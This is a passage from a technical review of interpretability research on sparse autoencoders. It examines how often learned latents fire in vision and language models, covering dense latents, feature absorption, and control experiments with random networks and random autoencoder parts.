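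The filter also complicates the comparison with language. Han and colleagues contrast their exponents with a value of about 1 for words, which fits only common words. In the two-part law for English, words beyond rank 7,873 have an exponent of 1.77, well within the range of Han and colleagues' exponents. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports Zipf-like vocabularies in models that search text, so the general pattern is not limited to images.

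*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model that learned from photographs without labels. It allowed an average of 8 active latents per token, so a latent fires on 0.025% of tokens on average. Under the earlier formula for random directions, √(*k*/*m*), the interference noise would be about 0.10 of the signal in DINOv2's 768 dimensions and 0.12 in SigLIP2's 1,152. Both are low enough for later layers to read most features, but the researchers chose the average number of active latents for both models. The DINOv2 dictionary also leaves up to 12% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the model may have more active features than the dictionary shows.

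DINOv2 uses 261 tokens per image, 256 for patches and five that carry information about the whole image. One latent fires on only one of those five tokens but does so in every image, so its firing rate is 100% by image and about 0.4% by token. Hundreds of other latents fire only on the registers, which are the other four of those five tokens. Some of these latents respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

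A latent that fires on a patch may not describe what is in that patch. For example, Fel and colleagues found latents that fire across an image containing a rabbit, except on the rabbit, and stop firing if the rabbit is removed. More patches can therefore carry information about an object than the object covers. Such latents can still be rare. If a class appears in 0.1% of images and covers 36% of each of them, a latent that fires on the object fires on 0.036% of all patches, and a latent that fires on the rest of those images fires on 0.064%.

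Rare latents in DINOv2 tend to fire more strongly, so counting firings alone understates how disruptive rare features are.

### Latents that are not rare

Researchers were unsure at first whether dense latents reflected the language model or were a flaw in the autoencoder, and some added penalties to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. They used dictionaries with 16,384 latents per layer.

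Their figures imply about 105 dense latents in the final layer, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add more than ten active latents to the average token. The other 16,000 or so would each have to fire on about 0.065% of tokens to add as many. The share of dense latents was fairly stable through the middle layers and rose in the last two.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent:

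| Kind | What it tracks | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for whole texts |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The current main idea of a passage | Middle layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
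| Nullspace | Parts of the activations with little direct effect on which token comes next | Last layers |

The first two kinds fit the word counts, which suggested that features for grammar and for position in a sentence would be common. The alphabet latents would be hard to predict from word counts alone, because they relate to the model's prediction of the next token. More specific ones fire less often. A latent for tokens that begin with R fires on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens that begin with "br" fires on 0.6%. Some nullspace latents affect how confident the model's prediction is, which is relevant at every token.

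A context-binding latent doesn't seem to have a fixed meaning. One pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the model uses such latents, Sun and colleagues artificially activated one member of a pair and had the model continue the text. Another language model then judged which member's examples the continuation resembled. When the examples came from the same text, at most about 5% of the judgments were unclear for the pairs that responded best, but 53% to 80% were unclear when the examples came from other texts. The latent may work like a slot that holds the current topic. Its high firing rate would then combine the rates of many topics, each of which could be rare.

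Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative, such as position relative to the middle of a text. Each pair occupies roughly one dimension. If all 105 dense latents in the final layer were paired, they would need only about 50 of the model's 2,304 dimensions. A model could therefore give each of these common features nearly a dimension to itself, which is optimal under the theory, and still have most of its dimensions left for rare ones.

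### Removing the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested whether the training procedure creates dense latents. They trained an autoencoder on activations from Gemma's final layer, removed all the directions that its dense latents covered, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Almost no dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions covered by an equally large set of latents that were not dense, a third autoencoder did learn dense latents. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

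If autoencoders produced dense latents regardless of the data, the second autoencoder should have produced them too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dense latents come from a specific part of the model's activations, but weaker evidence that each one matches a single feature of the model. An autoencoder might use a few dense latents to approximate many rare features in the same region, and removing the region would remove those latents too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rare features, and that others are combinations of the true dense features. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

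DINOv2 also has dense latents. Three of its 32,000 latents fire throughout the dataset, though fairly weakly, and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues conclude that the model combines a small set of always-active features with a much larger set of selective ones.

### Mixtures of archetypes

Fel and colleagues also question whether a sum of a few rare features is the right description of DINOv2's activations. The directions in their dictionary overlap more than random directions would, and some form opposite pairs, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Within an image, patch activations vary smoothly and occupy only a few dimensions, even after the researchers remove positional information.

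Co-occurrence explains little of this arrangement. Fel and colleagues compared how often each pair of latents fires together with how similar their directions are, and found a correlation of 0.28. They add that the method may produce some positive correlation by itself. When the toy models had room, they gave perpendicular directions to features that often fire together. If the trained model did the same, the correlation should not be positive. But the autoencoder in this study builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations, which may also make the directions more alike than the model's own features are.

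Their alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, describes activations as mixtures of archetypes, which are reference points such as a typical rabbit or the far left of an image. The archetypes belong to groups. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, and the activation *x* is the sum of these averages:

*x* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is archetype *j* in group *i*. The weights *z*ᵢⱼ can't be negative, and those within each active group add up to 1. A patch that shows a rabbit might combine points near "rabbit" in a group for animals, "left" in a group for position, and "foreground" in a group for depth.

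The hypothesis is plausible partly because of how these models work. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, produces a weighted average of vectors from the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. A layer then adds the outputs of several heads, and Fel and colleagues prove that the result has the form in the equation. DINOv2's training also compares images with a large set of learned prototypes, which may encourage such mixtures. This makes the hypothesis more plausible for DINOv2 than for models trained in other ways.

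Fel and colleagues present two main pieces of evidence. First, they moved in a straight line from one patch's activations to another's and found that the line quickly left the region where real activations lie. Paths made of short steps between similar patches stayed within it. The hypothesis predicts this result, but other kinds of curved surfaces could also produce it. Second, they rebuilt each image's activations as weighted averages of archetypes. With only ten archetypes per image, this worked about as well as the sparse autoencoder. But the archetypes were chosen separately for each image and had to cover only its contents, whereas the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. They describe their findings as compatible with the hypothesis rather than proof of it.

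Under the hypothesis, activity is still sparse in one sense, because only a few of the many groups are active on each token. Within a group, a firing rate has a different meaning. A patch can be partly rabbit and partly fox, so there may be no clear point at which "rabbit" switches on, just as an edge has no natural threshold. Archetypes in the same group also can't all be strong at once, since their weights add up to 1. A collision between two of them would be an ordinary mixture that the model uses to represent something in between, so the arithmetic of rare collisions would apply mainly to the groups.

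## Control experiments: whether the sparsity comes from the data

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder decides roughly how sparse its latents will be, either through the size penalty or by fixing how many can fire on each token. The latents would therefore fire rarely even if the data contained no rare features. To test whether low firing rates reflect the data, researchers have replaced one part of the experiment, such as the network's weights, the training images or the autoencoder's directions, with a random version and checked what changed.

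### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three untrained versions. One was the model before its first training step. In the second, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third was randomized the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. They also fed noise to the trained model by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

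To score an autoencoder, they sampled 100 of its latents and had another language model describe what each one responds to. That model then used the description to judge whether the latent had really fired on highlighted words in a text. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and untrained scores differed more for the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

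Average firing rates could not distinguish the versions of the model, because the autoencoders always kept 32 latents per token. The largest model's dictionary had 262,144 latents, so the average latent fired on 0.012% of tokens whether the model was trained, untrained or running on noise.

The scores may be similar because the text's own sparsity passes through an untrained network. In one randomized model, a latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The network had learned nothing about the name, but the token is rare in text and entered as the same vector each time. Multiplying activations by a matrix keeps this kind of sparsity, because a sum of a few directions from a large set becomes a sum of the same number of new directions. When the noise control removed the fixed vector for each token, the scores collapsed.

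An untrained network may also add apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues built artificial inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian noise. An autoencoder could describe the artificial inputs much more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy. After both passed through a small random network, the difference nearly disappeared. They do not settle whether random networks mostly preserve sparsity or mostly create it.

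The other interpretation is that the score is too weak. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. For example, one latent in the largest model was described as "economic concepts, development, and business". In the untrained models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The score doesn't reflect this difference, because a correct description of either kind of latent gets full marks.

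Both readings are probably right. The latents in untrained networks do reflect rare single tokens in the data, but anyone can count those without a network. The experiment provides little evidence about how often a trained model's more abstract features fire.

### Random images and random labels

Researchers can avoid autoencoders by recording how often a network's neurons fire. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) did this for T5, a language model, and ViT, an image classifier. Both are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and both had ReLU neurons. Before training, about half the neurons were active on any input. After training, about 3% were active in T5 and 6.3% in ViT, although nothing in the training explicitly rewarded sparsity. The remaining activity was spread across many neurons. In T5's first layer, every neuron fired at least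 occasionally, and about 93.5% fired on less than 10% of tokens.

Li and colleagues tested whether this sparsity depends on natural data. They trained a ViT on real images with random labels, and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. In a third test, they combined random pixels with random labels and never repeated an image, so that the network could not memorize its training data. Between about 10% and 20% of neurons in the middle layers were then active, which is higher than with natural images but still far below half.

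Images of random pixels contain no dog heads, and any edges or curves in them are accidental. A low share of active neurons therefore doesn't show that the data have rare features. The data do have some effect, since random images made the last few layers denser and the first four sparser.

Li and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the training process, and they prove that this is how training starts. Suppose a neuron has activation *a*ᵢ and output weights *v*ᵢ. At the start, those weights are random and unrelated to the correct answer, so whatever the neuron contributes is, on average, error. For half the squared error, the average slope with respect to *a*ᵢ is

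*a*ᵢ × (average of |*v*ᵢ|²)

The derivative of the error with respect to a neuron's activation is positive for every active neuron, so reducing the error means reducing its activation. The sign doesn't depend on the input or the correct answer. The proof covers only the first training step, because the output weights depend on the data after that. In T5, the share of active neurons kept falling for a while and then leveled off.

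A high threshold alone can produce a low firing rate. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve and the neuron fires only when that input is more than 1.53 standard deviations above average, it fires 6.3% of the time, even if no distinct feature is ever present. Li and colleagues also found that widening a layer lowered the percentage of neurons that were active but increased how many were active.

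Newer language models mostly use smoother functions than the ReLU, so their neurons are rarely at exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead measured what share of a model's activations they could set to zero, starting with the smallest, before it lost more than 1% of its performance. Across models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen families, this share was generally higher in larger models. It also varied by task, from about 51% to 83% for LLaDA-8B, which writes by gradually filling in a whole passage.

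These figures measure how much of its activity a model can do without, not how many features are present. Szatkowski and colleagues cite several later attempts to explain the sparsity theoretically, and studies that link it to the activation function and the amount of training data. Their own experiments use no random data, so they can't show whether the sparsity in these models comes from the text or from training.

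### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed every latent's decoder direction at random, so only the encoder could learn. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so each latent could learn only its threshold and decoder direction. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

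These versions scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on the share of variance in the activations they explained (79% versus 85%). They were also about as good for making targeted changes to the model's behavior. One comparison on Gemma 2 2B used 73,728 latents with an average of 160 active per token, so the average latent fired on 0.22% of tokens regardless of how much of the autoencoder was random.

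The result does only limited damage to the case for sparse autoencoders. When only the decoder is random, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is what the interpretability score measures. The third version also leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting direction. But the experiment does show that good scores and sparse latents together don't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

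### Allowing too few latents to fire

If researchers choose the average number of active latents, a choice that differs from the true load can make an autoencoder mix features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial data with 50 features and a true load of 11. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned every feature correctly. One with 18 learned many of them but mixed up others. In one with five, every latent was a mixture of features.

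The mixtures arise because they reduce the error. When two features often appear together, a latent that combines them can account for some of both while counting as only one of the five active latents. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the correct features. Latents also contain negative amounts of features that seldom appear with their main feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

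One sign of this problem can be measured without knowing the true features. Latents that mix the same features have more similar directions, so the average similarity between latents should be lowest near the true load. In the artificial data, it was lowest at 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, similarity rose sharply once the allowed load fell below about 200. Linear probes that used only a few latents to detect labeled concepts also worked best at a load of about 200.

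A load of 200 active latents gives an average firing rate of 0.6% in a dictionary of that size. A load of 50 would have given 0.15%, a fourfold difference caused entirely by a setting the researchers chose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that many public autoencoders have loads below 100, even for large models.

The figure of 200 is a rough estimate. In one layer of Gemma, similarity stayed low over a wide range of loads, so the method is better at ruling out loads that are too small than at finding the right one. At a load of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which suggests no single load suits every latent.

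One part of the experiment does suggest that an autoencoder can respond to the data's own sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent learns its own threshold, with a range of sparsity penalties. Over much of that range, the load stayed near the true value of 11 instead of falling steadily as the penalty rose. A similar plateau in a language model would be better evidence of the true load than a load that researchers had chosen themselves.

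### When general latents miss specific cases

Feature absorption makes general features look rarer than they are. For example, a "dog" latent may not fire when a poodle appears. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles to one another. A general feature was present in 25% of samples, and a specific feature was present in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder's latent for the general feature stayed off whenever the specific one was present, so it fired on 20% of samples instead of 25%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four.

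They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words because the right answer is easy to check. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

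To check that the model relied on this contribution, Chanin and colleagues turned off the "short" latent and measured how strongly the model favored S when asked for the word's first letter. This had a much larger effect than turning off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. The model evidently still represented the first letter of "short", even though the latent named for that feature did not activate.

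Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measurements understate it because they counted only cases where the main latents were completely off and a single other latent had most of the effect.

Absorption also lowers the measured load, since one latent fires in place of two. But latents can also fire too often, which would make a feature look too common. In the first-letter tests, autoencoders with a high load tended to have latents that fired on most of the right tokens but also on many wrong ones.

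### Which features an autoencoder can recover

Some errors remain even if training finds the best possible solution. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze a simple autoencoder with no biases and no size penalty. They prove that when features that share space form opposite pairs or polygons, one of the best solutions gives each latent the direction of a true feature. The latents' values can still be wrong. For example, if three features 120 degrees apart, like the earlier red, green and blue, have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their latents have values of 0.3, 0 and 0. Two of the features are present but their latents don't fire, so counting firings would underestimate how often those features occur.

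Cui and colleagues prove that such an autoencoder recovers every feature in the limit where sparsity, *S*, approaches 1. In that limit, almost every input has at most one active feature, so no other feature interferes with it. The earlier layer of a million rare features, with an average load of 100, is far from this limit. The proof also assumes that no two directions have a positive overlap, which is possible only with at most two features per dimension.

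Real autoencoders can do better than this guarantee. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each with a firing rate of 0.625%, so an average of 20 features were active in each sample. The earlier formula for random directions puts the noise in each reading at about 0.45 of the signal, which makes this a hard test. An autoencoder that kept exactly 20 latents active on every sample still recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other types, which let the number of active latents vary between samples, recovered almost none of the features, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

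Unequal firing rates made the task harder for the successful type. Korznikov and colleagues spread the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, and kept the load at about 20. The best type now recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most frequent ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

An autoencoder can miss many features and still capture most firings because firing rates are so uneven. The most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. The top 9% fire on about 4% of samples on average, compared with 0.6% for the full set, so the bias towards common features can be large. This bias makes features look more common than they are, while absorption makes them look rarer, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

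### Structure in the data or in the model

Even a perfect description of a model's activations might not describe the features that the model uses. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which explain their statistical patterns, from features of the model, which its later layers use in their calculations. Activations are transformed data, so they can contain patterns that the model never uses. For example, a model's two inputs might always fall on a complicated curve, while the model treats them as unrelated. Someone studying only the activations would find the curve and could mistake it for something the model had learned.

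Two of their other examples concern firing rates. In one, a model represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers use color and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents would learn one for each combination, because then only one latent has to fire per input instead of two. The effect on firing rates grows with the number of colors and shapes. With ten equally common colors and ten equally common shapes, the model would have 20 features that each fire 10% of the time, but the autoencoder could learn 100 latents that each fire 1% of the time. The load, or number active per input, would fall from two to one.

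The other example is a quantity that varies continuously. An autoencoder can split the curve representing such a quantity into hundreds of short segments, with a latent for each. Bushnaq and Chughtai report that this happens with a token's position in the text in GPT-2 small. Every token has a position, so this information is never absent. But if 500 latents divided the positions evenly and one fired at a time, each would fire on only 0.2% of tokens.

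Some readers of the post replied that a latent for red squares is still useful because it shows that the model represents both redness and squareness, and researchers can trace its effects on later layers to see how the model uses them. The counterargument is that the model's raw neurons also contain all of this information, and an autoencoder is supposed to find the combinations that matter. If researchers need later layers to identify those combinations, the activations of one layer were not enough. Bushnaq and Chughtai suggest using information from several layers at once or studying the weights directly.

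Another reader gave a different reason for using data. Someone who knows all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B still doesn't know what A and B are. The same weights could be harmless with one kind of data and dangerous with another, so an account of what a model's features mean has to refer to the data.

The dispute affects the evidence for rare features less than the evidence for superposition. Mentions of pizza are rare in text whether or not a model uses them. But to show that a model can store a pizza feature with little interference because the feature is rare, we have to know that the model has the feature and how often it is active. Turning a latent off and watching the model's output change, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", helps show that the model has the feature. It doesn't show how often the feature is active, because the latent may fire only some of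 the times the feature is active.

### Which measurements survive

These controls don't affect the counts of objects and words, because those counts don't depend on the activations of the network under study. A latent's firing rate is credible when an independent count supports it, as with the Arabic script latent. The pizza latent in GPT-2 small has no such check, and other latents may cover some mentions of pizza. But its firing rate was about 200 times below the level at which sharing space becomes difficult, so the feature would still be rare enough to share space even if its true rate were ten times the measured one.

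The firing rates of dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are less likely than those of rare latents to be artifacts of the autoencoder, because training usually rewards keeping latents off. Sun and colleagues' experiment with removing the dense directions also suggests that the density of these latents is not an artifact.

Average firing rates across whole dictionaries are much weaker evidence, because researchers often choose the load, as they did for SigLIP2 and DINOv2. The share of active neurons in a transformer is not good evidence of rare features either, because it is also low after training on random pixels.

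The true load of a language model is still uncertain, by enough to change how often absent features would be mistaken for present ones. If features in Gemma 2 2B had random directions, a load of 100 would give noise of about 0.21 of the signal, and a cutoff at half the signal would count about 0.8% of absent features as present. At a load of 200, the noise would be about 0.29 of the signal, and the same cutoff would count about 4.5% of absent features as present.
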